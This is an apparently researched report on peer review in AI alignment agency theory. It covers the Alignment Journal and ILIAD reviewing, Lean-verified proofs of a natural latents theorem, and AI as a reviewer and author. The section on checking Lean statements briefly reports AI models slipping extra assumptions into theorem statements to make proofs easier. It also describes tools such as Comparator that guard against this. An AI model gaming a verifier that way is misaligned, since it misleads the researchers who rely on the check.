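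The shortage of referees is a better excuse for some subjects than for others. Very few people could have reviewed the later parts of infra-Bayesianism in 2021, and an editor might have had to ask Kosoy's own collaborators. But philosophers had argued about Newcomb's problem for decades, and several had published on closely related decision theories. They knew the problem well enough to review a paper on updateless decision theory, though they were demanding and might have rejected it.

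Not submitting to a journal is easiest to justify when the work is unfinished. Referees can do little with a definition that its author expects to replace next month, and a forum is a better place to find out whether it is any good. The choice is harder to justify once a theory has settled. Dai had corrected the coordination problem in updateless decision theory by 2010, and the theory's basic form changed little before the first proofs appeared.

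The lack of a career reward explains much of why so few results were sent to journals, but it doesn't justify it. An author does nearly all the work of turning a post into a paper, while much of the benefit goes to readers who want to know whether they can rely on the result. An independent researcher can therefore sensibly decide not to submit, even though the field may be worse off. University mathematicians have to do the same work, but their employers reward them for it.

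## What do the new reviewed venues for alignment theory add?

Nobody on the Alignment Forum has to read a theorem closely, and few authors send their results to journals with reviewers who would. Since 2024 a group of researchers has been trying to change this by creating reviewed venues for the field. They began with the proceedings of the ILIAD conference, and in 2026 they started the Alignment Journal.

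### A slow first issue

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference, in Berkeley in August and September 2024. The organisers explain in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that they decided to hold a conference and follow it with a journal because game theory, cybernetics and several other fields had benefited from doing so early on.

The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, although the organisers thought it should take two at most. They had never run a review process, had more pressing work to do, and found it hard to hold every paper to the same standard. They also assigned reviews badly, giving everyone who submitted a paper two others at random. This gave every paper some readers, but not necessarily ones who could find its mistakes. A comment on the forum at least comes from someone interested enough to read the post.

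The organisers had been most unsure about getting enough submissions. They got enough and thought the overall quality was good, so they planned a second issue.

### Paying the reviewers

For ODYSSEY, the ILIAD conference of August 2025, the organisers offered to pay $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it favoured the paper. They offered another $100 to the reviewer who wrote the "reviewer abstract", a public summary published beside the authors' own. In April 2026 the organisers of the Alignment Journal put the total at about $850 per paper, based on 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each plus $100 for the abstract. If every review was at least useful, that average implies that the editors rated about half of them excellent.

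Other changes made submission easier for people used to the forum. The organisers aimed to accept papers in the forum's format and do the typesetting themselves, and authors could publish the same work elsewhere. The organisers were also willing to consider unusual subjects. When one reader asked about papers linking agency theory to game theory or to the study of large social systems, an organiser answered that an imperfect review of a worthwhile paper was better than none, and that reviewers could use their abstract to explain how unsure they were.

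It is hard to tell how much the payments helped. By April 2026 the organisers had neither paid the reviewers nor asked them about the scheme. The first reports arrived promptly and the replies after the conference were slow, but the conference deadline may explain this just as well as the payments do.

### What Herrmann's abstract tells a reader

The organisers asked for reviewer abstracts of 150 to 500 words that would help people decide whether to read the paper. Reviewers had to describe any weaknesses so that readers could judge for themselves. The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to argue over the wording, but very few did.

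Abram Demski's "Communication & Trust", one of the ODYSSEY papers, is a sequel to *Understanding Trust*, which needed strong assumptions for its proofs about updateless agents. In the new paper, Demski lets the agent communicate with itself at other moments.

The earlier red and green button problem shows why this could help. The agent could get stuck on red, although pressing green twice would win more. Now suppose it can leave itself a note to press green. If it is sure it will follow the note, green is worth $10 and red nothing, so it presses green and has no need to rewrite itself. But if it thinks there is less than a one-third chance that it will follow the note in its other choice, it still prefers red.

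Demski's own abstract describes the background and approach but not the theorems, which the philosopher Daniel Herrmann states in the reviewer abstract. In certain fair decision problems, an updateless agent that believes it will follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski also gives conditions under which this belief is self-fulfilling, as it is for the agent that trusts its note. Herrmann suggests that the definition of a fair problem may matter more than either theorem. If researchers could agree on a definition, they might be able to compare decision theories without assuming the answer.

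Herrmann also warns readers about several features of the paper:

- The formalism is dense and draws on Garrabrant's finite factored sets.
- The theorems rely on strong assumptions, and readers who want new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic.
- Copies of the agent must be able to recognise each other and coordinate.
- The framework treats two copies that see different things in the same way as one agent that might see either. This suits updateless theories better than their rivals, so the framework is less useful for choosing between them.

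A karma score can't convey any of this. Herrmann also makes clear in the abstract that the paper would benefit people interested in updateless decision theory or in how to evaluate decision theories.

But Herrmann doesn't mention checking the proofs, and writes only that the assumptions "require careful scrutiny". Readers therefore learn what the theorems depend on, but not how closely anyone has examined the proofs. Another ODYSSEY abstract is also most informative about the importance of the result. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson had worked out when very wide, randomly initialised neural networks behave like random functions. Their anonymous reviewer called this "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. Few readers could have guessed that from the paper's own abstract.

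### Who runs the Alignment Journal, and what will it accept?

Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, the managing editors, announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026. In September the journal introduced a board of eight senior editors, who have authority over its scholarly decisions and usually recruit another researcher to handle each paper. Vanessa Kosoy is the senior editor closest to agency theory. The others include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, and the mathematician Daniel Murfet. The journal's seven advisers include Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

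Kosoy is on the journal's board and can judge papers on infra-Bayesianism, but many of the people qualified to review them have worked with Kosoy. The organisers had not settled a conflict-of-interest policy by April 2026, though the September plan allows an adviser to act as ombudsman and hear complaints against editors.

The editors have three main criteria. A paper must be *correct*, which includes stating each caveat as prominently as its seriousness deserves. It must offer *insight* into how intelligent systems work. It must also have *value*, meaning that it should be the best thing at least some alignment researchers could read at the moment. It doesn't have to be strictly novel, so a rewriting of an existing theory, such as Brittany Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism, might qualify.

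A paper's main claim must also remain significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Most agency theory meets this requirement easily because it doesn't mention any.

The editors say they want more negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. Several have appeared on the forum, such as Harms's account of why a formula for human power fails and Harwood and Gillen's counterexample to the natural latents lemma, which was first posted as a comment. A journal article would have given Harwood and Gillen more credit and made their refutation easier to find, but the editors would have had to judge it valuable enough to publish.

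More speculative work has less chance of being accepted. A commenter on the first announcement argued that most key questions about alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would take philosophy that even its author considered unsettled. An organiser replied that the journal could only review a subject well if it had a good editor for it, and that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. But the organiser also saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and suggested that someone compile a list of model papers. The commenter proposed Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, and accepted that some of the more exploratory essays probably couldn't go in a journal.

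The September rules put the boundary somewhere in between. The editors welcome decision theory, moral philosophy and any conceptual argument that is "precise enough to be wrong", but they will reject without review an essay about a research agenda unless it makes a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Authors who have not yet found the right definition would therefore still need the forum.

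### Preprints and private reviews

Before submitting a paper, authors must post it under their own names on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers. This could be an obstacle for independent researchers whose work arXiv has rejected, though the editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't accept.

Unlike the ILIAD proceedings, the journal is archival. It publishes a permanent version of record, and authors can't publish the same work in another journal or at a conference. They may submit a paper that has already appeared at a workshop or conference if they have substantially extended it. Adding proofs that the earlier version left out isn't enough, even though a mathematician might think those proofs most need review.

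Under a tentative plan the organisers set out in April, reviewers know who the authors are but stay anonymous to them, and the discussion between them is private. The organisers expect this to make reviewers more honest and to protect junior ones from reprisals. Once the editors accept a paper, they normally reveal the reviewers' names and publish the reviewer abstract. If the authors object to the abstract and can't get it changed, they can withdraw the paper.

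If the editors reject a paper, the reviewers stay anonymous, but the authors can publish the discussion if they think it was unfair. The organisers recognise that an anonymous reviewer could still get a good paper rejected. The journal lists submissions publicly during review, so readers can work out which ones were never published. Most feedback on the public listing had been positive, but the organisers thought it might deter authors from fields without a tradition of open review.

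### What is a review worth?

The April plan suggested a starting formula for payments. A reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices, and the editors would double this for an excellent review. They would add $100 for each week by which the review beat a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, this gives:

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with abstract |
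|---|---:|---:|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | – | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The organisers thought an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable, three and a half times the cost at ODYSSEY. They pointed out that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, and that journals often charge authors $1,000 to $5,000 to publish one.

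This formula doesn't suit mathematics very well. In Appel and Kosoy's 83-page paper on regret bounds, the proofs begin after page 13. The base pay is $360 if the proofs count as an appendix and $1,760 if they count as part of the paper. At the lower rate, reviewers would earn nothing extra for reading the proofs, where an error is most likely to be. Short papers can also take a long time, as the natural latents lemma did, but the base pay for a five-page paper is only $200. The organisers believe that a reviewer's work grows roughly in proportion to a paper's length, but they expect to adjust the formula and would consider special rules for long appendices.

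Payment may also change why people review. The organisers mention a case from Israel, where more parents collected their children late after day-care centres began to fine them, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. Reviewers might likewise stop feeling that they are doing colleagues a favour. They might dispute the editors' ratings, and editors might favour their friends. Universities might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable donations. Many government employees and some foreign students can't legally accept the money, so the organisers intend to let reviewers direct it to a charity, which they admit is a much weaker incentive. They are prepared to drop payments if the effects are bad.

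Commenters also worried about the journal's own funding. One asked what would happen if AI companies offered support, hoping to make their evaluations of AI capabilities more prestigious. An organiser thought the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit. The journal's first year of funding came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors.

### Will it waste people's time?

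Some researchers doubt that formal review is worth the effort. The physicist who commented on *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, whose referees had found only a typo, thought peer review mainly serves to guard status. The Alignment Journal's organisers acknowledged in their first announcement that a badly run journal could waste researchers' time or become a bottleneck for people chasing status. They promised to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewer workloads and author satisfaction, and to continue only if community feedback was good.

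Another commenter expected a growing flood of poor machine-written papers. The organisers replied that editors would at first reject these by hand, so reviewers would rarely see them. They cited the physics journal *Quantum*, which waives its fees for anyone who asks and had not been overrun after about ten years.

The organisers' best protection against wasted effort may be the way they choose reviewers. Anyone can volunteer to review a listed submission, and the editors then decide whether that person has the right background. This lets people read what interests them, which is one of the forum's main strengths, and avoids the random assignments of the first ILIAD issue.

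### The first submissions

In September 2026 the editors began inviting selected authors to submit, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that submissions were open. By then they were calling reviewer abstracts "review summaries".

That day the homepage of the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review. Two had no reviewers yet, and the editors had filled three of the nine reviewer places in total. The page listed no accepted papers in agency theory or any other subject.

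One of the four, "General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity", clearly belongs to agency theory. It is about whether a capable agent must have a model of its surroundings, the question that Santiago Cifuentes took up at Dovetail. An earlier theorem showed that if an agent is nearly optimal at a wide enough range of tasks, we can approximately reconstruct its environment just by asking it questions.

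For example, suppose a door sometimes opens when the agent pushes it. We let the agent choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes: the door opens more than *k* times, or it opens at most *k* times. If each push opens the door with probability 0.3, a good agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 20 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 40, and switches at about 30. By varying *k*, we can learn the probability from the agent's choices without looking inside it.

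The earlier theorem assumed that the agent never acts randomly and can observe everything in its environment. The new paper removes both assumptions and also applies to less capable agents. The editors found one of its two reviewers.

### The journal beside the forum

The journal and the forum do the jobs of peer review in very different ways:

| Job | Alignment Forum | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
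| Checking proofs | Any reader may, but nobody has to | Two or three reviewers, whom the journal pays |
| Judging importance | Karma, curation and the annual review | The editors' decision, a review summary and probably awards |
| Improving the work | Public comments, often within hours | A private discussion before publication |
| Certifying it for outsiders | No decision that most universities recognise | Acceptance by editors with established reputations |
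| Fixing a citable version | The author can keep editing | A permanent version with a DOI |

The journal's clearest advantage is in checking proofs, because an editor can ask a reviewer to report on the whole argument. A paid reviewer might still have missed the flaw in the natural latents lemma, but would have been responsible for checking the proof and could have insisted on a better justification of the scaling step.

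On the forum, anyone could learn from the missing argument that an author of *Natural Latents: The Math* supplied in the comments. The journal's discussion is private, so other readers would benefit only if the author added the argument to the paper or the reviewer mentioned it in the summary. The journal is also slower, although every submission must already be public as a preprint. The organisers hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission.

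Certification will take longest to establish, because a hiring committee learns little from acceptance by a journal it has never heard of. Several of the editors and advisers are well known in universities, which should help. Some readers of the first announcement thought that phrases such as "the core bet" would make academics think it wasn't meant for them, and the organisers promised to write more conventionally.

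The supply of reviewers will probably be a tighter limit than money on how much agency theory the journal can review. Arb Research listed 18 outputs in the field's three main agendas in 2025. At $3,000 each, the journal could have reviewed them all for $54,000, about what it costs to produce one inexpensive American paper. But at ODYSSEY's average of 2.5 reviews per paper, it would also have needed 45 reviews, mostly from the small group of people who wrote those outputs.

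## How much reviewing can machine-checked proofs and AI readers do?

Agency theorists have good reason to let computers check their proofs, because so few people are qualified to review them. On 11 August 2026, a year after announcing the false proof about natural latents, David Lorell published a valid one. Lorell had spent about a month trying different ways to get language models to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step.

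The theorem concerns two observed variables, X and Y, that can each take finitely many values. A natural latent's total error is the sum of its three errors. For any such X and Y, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1771 times that of any stochastic latent.

Wentworth and Lorell's original conjecture limited each error separately. If a stochastic latent's errors are each at most ε, they total at most 3ε, so by the new theorem there is a deterministic latent with errors of at most 5313ε, compared with 9ε in the false proof.

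Readers soon lowered the constant. One used Anthropic's Claude Fable to bring it down to 698, and a later contribution reached 96. Lorell's numerical tests had suggested that the best possible value was about 1.84, close to the 1.82 that Harwood and Gillen had found, but a reader showed that it is at least 1.948, so the earlier searches had missed the worst cases. That reader also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of variables, with a constant that depends on their number.

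Even a factor of 96 is too large to be much use for small variables. For two binary variables, the better of a constant latent and a copy of X has a total error of at most half a bit. The theorem can improve on that only if some stochastic latent has a total error below about 0.005 bits, or 0.0003 bits with the original factor of 1771. The theorem is more useful when X and Y are long strings, because the constant and the copy can then have much larger errors.

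### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final check, accepts the proof only if the statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that the file uses. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes this check from working out what the statement means, which the kernel can't do.

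An author can get Lean to accept a file without a complete proof by writing "sorry" in place of a missing argument or by adding an axiom, which needs no proof. According to Lean's documentation, a false axiom makes every statement provable, and Lean can't check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) estimated that every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. One command lists all the axioms behind a theorem and reveals any missing arguments. An ordinary proof needs only three standard axioms.

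The Lean Language Reference recommends stricter precautions for proofs that may be designed to mislead, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The strictest precaution uses a tool called Comparator. Someone writes the statement to be proved in a separate, trusted file and lists the permitted axioms, according to the tool's page in Lean's package index. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, so that the proof's code can't interfere with the check, and confirms that it proves exactly the trusted statement.

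Machine-checked proofs still rely on Lean's kernel. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions that programmers recently had to fix a bug that affected the kernel's ability to reject false proofs. Comparator can run a second kernel as a safeguard.

One reader of Lorell's post asked an AI model to check the version with the constant 698. The model rebuilt the whole project, which took 8,734 jobs, and found no missing arguments and only the three standard axioms. It also found that the new file proved the 698 bound as a separate result, but its general theorem still gave 1771. Both bounds were correct, but anyone who used the general theorem would have got the weaker one.

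### Is it the right theorem?

The hardest part to check by machine is whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. Xena gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, but nobody could prove it.

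A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof, which Lean would accept. Lorell's theorem gives one constant for all X and Y. If the Lean version had allowed a different constant for each X and Y, it would have sounded similar but been almost trivial. If the best stochastic latent has some error, a large enough constant always works. If it has none, a perfect deterministic latent exists, as Wentworth and Lorell already knew.

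An author can also slip an assumption into the theorem's statement, where the list of axioms won't reveal it. One reader of Lorell's post had seen AI models do this to make their task easier. Rute mentions an extreme version, in which a theorem's conditions contradict each other. The theorem is then true only because nothing satisfies them.

Lorell's theorem had an unusually good check against such mistakes. A reader had written a Lean version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's post appeared. The reader then used a short proof to derive the handwritten version from Lorell's, and ran the result through Comparator. If Lorell's version had contained an extra assumption, this derivation would have failed. The reader no longer had to trust anything an AI model had written, only their own statement of the conjecture.

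The extension to more variables shows how easily an author can miss a mistake. Its author had checked the definitions and was happy with them, then realised that Lean had correctly verified a theorem about a weaker kind of natural latent than intended. We can recover the weaker kind from the remaining variables when any one is left out, and the stronger kind from any single variable. These are the same for two variables but not for three, just as a secret can be divided among three people so that any two can reconstruct it but no one can do so alone. The author later added proofs for the stronger kind and everything in between.

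Checking a statement is easier in some subjects than in others. Xena describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Lorell's statement needs only finite probability distributions and a few standard information-theoretic quantities, and a reader who checked the definitions thought they were right. To verify the original infra-Bayesianism sequence, someone would first have to define its a-measures and infradistributions in Lean, then persuade other people to check those definitions. The best-documented Lean proofs in agency theory so far are of results on natural latents, which belong to a part of the field that is relatively easy to formalise.

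Readers should also check which theorem a Lean file proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might easily assume the main theorem had been checked.

### A counterexample from an AI model

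A reader of Lorell's post disliked the use of total error, which lets a deterministic latent make up for a larger mediation error with smaller redundancy errors. The reader wanted a stronger theorem, stating that for every stochastic latent there is a deterministic one whose mediation error is no larger and whose redundancy errors are larger by at most a constant factor.

Another reader, who admitted to not understanding the mathematics, replied with a counterexample written by Claude Opus 5. In it, X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of X that is wrong with probability 0.11. Knowing either one leaves about half a bit of uncertainty about the other, so they share about half a bit of information. The stochastic latent copies X with probability 0.1, independently of X and Y, and is otherwise blank.

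| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, added together | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copies X with probability 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always copies X | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The random latent explains the connection between X and Y a tenth of the time, so its mediation error is 90% of half a bit, or 0.45 bits. Its redundancy error is a tenth of a full copy's. A constant latent has no redundancy error, but its mediation error is 0.5 bits, which exceeds the 0.45-bit limit. A deterministic latent must therefore take at least two values to meet the limit.

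No such latent has redundancy errors totalling less than half a bit, even if it depends on both X and Y, a possibility that Harwood and Gillen had also considered. To see why, we can put the four combinations of X and Y at the corners of a square, so that each side joins two combinations that share a value of X or Y. If the latent differs between the ends of a side, someone who knows only the shared value can't be sure of the latent, which adds a quarter of a bit to the redundancy errors. A latent that changes along one side must change again before we return to the start, so at least two sides contribute.

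Every allowed deterministic latent therefore has at least ten times the redundancy error of the random one. If the biased coin lands heads with probability 0.001, the random latent's redundancy error falls to 0.0005 bits. The constant latent's mediation error is still slightly too large, so the lowest deterministic redundancy error stays at 0.5 bits and the ratio is 1,000. We can make the ratio as large as we like by making heads rarer.

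This doesn't contradict Lorell's theorem, because all three latents have the same total error. The counterexample also depends on enforcing the mediation limit exactly. If we let the deterministic latent exceed it by 0.01 bits, the constant latent qualifies whenever the probability of heads is 0.02 or less, and the ratio in this family never exceeds 50. The reader who had proposed the stronger theorem agreed that it was false and began looking at a weaker version.

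This comment was short enough for other people to verify by hand, as the best comments from human readers are. Someone in the discussion needed to understand it, but that person didn't have to be the one who posted it.

### A valid proof that nobody can explain

Lorell chose not to write the proof in prose, joking that it wasn't fit for human company, and admitted to not having studied very carefully how it works. Lorell saw this as both a drawback and an advantage of using Lean.

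An engineer who wants to know that a program will never crash may not need to understand the proof. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, argued that once a statement is correct, it matters in theory only that a proof exists. Agency theorists, however, usually want to know why a theorem is true, because the reason may suggest better definitions or apply to other problems.

One commenter asked Lorell why such a simple-looking conjecture had been so hard to prove, and whether the field lacked a theory in which the proof would be short or the conjecture was unnatural. Lorell didn't know, but hoped a simpler proof would help. Lorell also wanted a constructive proof, which would show how to build the deterministic latent.

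This is partly why people kept trying to reduce the constant. When someone asked whether 500 would be more useful than 1771, the answer was that if the true value is about 2, a proof of 500 probably relies on methods that reveal little about the problem, while a nearly exact bound would have to reflect the problem's structure. Another reader gave up after about two weeks of prompting Claude Fable to prove the conjecture, because the model kept finding and fixing flaws in its own argument. That reader promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant.

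A Lean proof also can't show how much the theorem matters. In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* described the result as likely to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". A year later, one contributor to the discussion of the valid proof didn't think it was particularly important to the wider research programme.

When a paper has both a prose proof and a Lean proof, the Lean proof may not confirm the prose one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's theorem about fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. An AI model can change the argument while producing a file that Lean will accept. The theorem is still proved, but a reader who wants to reuse a step from the prose has to check that step separately. Lorell avoided this problem by not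 publishing a prose proof.

### AI reports for human reviewers

Most work in agency theory isn't in Lean, and some of it is too informal to translate. AI models can still read it. The organisers of the Alignment Journal plan to use them in three ways:

- **Finding reviewers.** A model would suggest people from neighbouring fields whom the editors might not know. Tools based on citations can miss two groups that study the same problem in different words and never cite each other, as happened with updateless decision theory and Meacham's cohesive decision theory.
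- **Screening submissions.** A model would look for mistakes that an editor could confirm from a paragraph or two. If this proves accurate, the journal might automatically return flawed papers to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism.
- **Reporting to reviewers.** The journal would buy a report from a specialised service, which costs about $30 and takes up to half an hour.

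Reviewers would see the AI report only after submitting their own first report. The organisers worry that reviewers who read it earlier could repeat its complaints and overlook whatever it missed. Journals often withhold other reviewers' reports for the same reason. The organisers accept that the delay may waste time when the AI report raises a problem the reviewers would have wanted to discuss from the start.

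They don't plan to restrict reviewers' own use of AI. Reviewers must disclose it to everyone in the review discussion. They are also responsible for what they write, so repeating a model's mistake is as serious as repeating a colleague's false claim.

The best evidence cited on AI reviewing comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference that gave each of its 22,977 fully reviewed submissions one AI review, without a score. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents most often complained that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly, and they also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors than the human ones.

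The survey measured opinions, and authors were more enthusiastic than the people running the review process. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that humans would struggle to find, but 49% said it had missed things humans would catch, and only 14% had changed their evaluation because of it.

If these results carry over to mathematics, AI readers would be strongest on details, which Rohin Shah expected reviewers on the forum to neglect. Having a model work through the details for $30 would cost far less than paying for the 20 hours that Harwood and Gillen needed to find the flaw in the natural latents lemma.

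### AI-written posts on LessWrong

LessWrong's editors have been more cautious about AI as an author. In their 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, they asked people who used AI writing assistance to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or at least an hour on a 3,000-word proof.

The March 2026 policy depends more on who wrote the words. According to *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*, authors may use AI to research and develop their ideas, but text that uses the AI's wording no longer counts as human writing and must go in a labelled block. Code is exempt.

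This exemption suits formal mathematics. An author can write the statement and explanation, as Lorell did, and leave the proof in Lean. If the same model had written its argument in English, the author would have had to label it, and many readers might have skipped it. The rule is therefore less strict for machine-written proofs that a computer can check than for those that need a human reader, regardless of whether the proofs are correct.

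One moderator gave another reason for caution in the comments on *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*. The moderator argued that people who write something themselves implicitly vouch that each statement is interesting enough to belong in the conversation, but readers can't assume this of a generated paragraph. A critic of the policy replied, in effect, that good automated research should be enough, and that authors shouldn't also have to persuade people to read it despite its origin. The critic added that the people best at producing such research may not be the ones the community already trusts.

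This matters most for newcomers. The moderators hold a first post to a higher standard and warn that one co-written with AI will probably fail. In *a letter to the editor*, a new member who had looked through the rejected posts was surprised at how many the moderators had turned down as machine-written. An independent researcher who has a sound theorem but relies on a model to write clear English could be rejected too. But plausible, empty proofs would take up the time of the few people able to check real ones.

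### What worries mathematicians

Many mathematicians share these concerns. In June 2026, Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology and 15 colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. They warned that AI tools put more pressure on reviewers by producing unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. They extended the warning to formal proofs because translating between human concepts and computer code is difficult. That September, Tao (2026) announced another declaration on mathematics and AI, by 25 Fields Medalists.

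Portegies and colleagues want authors to disclose their tools, supply formal proofs where feasible and take full responsibility for correctness. They suggest that mathematical organisations could require people to describe the central arguments that automated tools produce. Lorell disclosed the use of AI and published a formal proof, but didn't give a human description of the argument. Authors also can't easily take full responsibility for a proof they haven't studied, although they can reasonably be responsible for the statement and running the checks.

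The declaration also calls for mathematicians to keep publishing in peer-reviewed venues, since blog posts "cannot replace peer-review or community scrutiny". Lorell's theorem got plenty of community scrutiny on the forum, where within weeks readers had tested the statement, improved the bound and refuted a stronger version. Much of this was possible because nobody had to check the steps of the proof.

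Mathematicians may also choose problems because machines can solve them, and neglect ones that experts consider deeper. The contributor who doubted the importance of Lorell's theorem had still used a great many tokens on it, though little of their own time, because it was a fun challenge.
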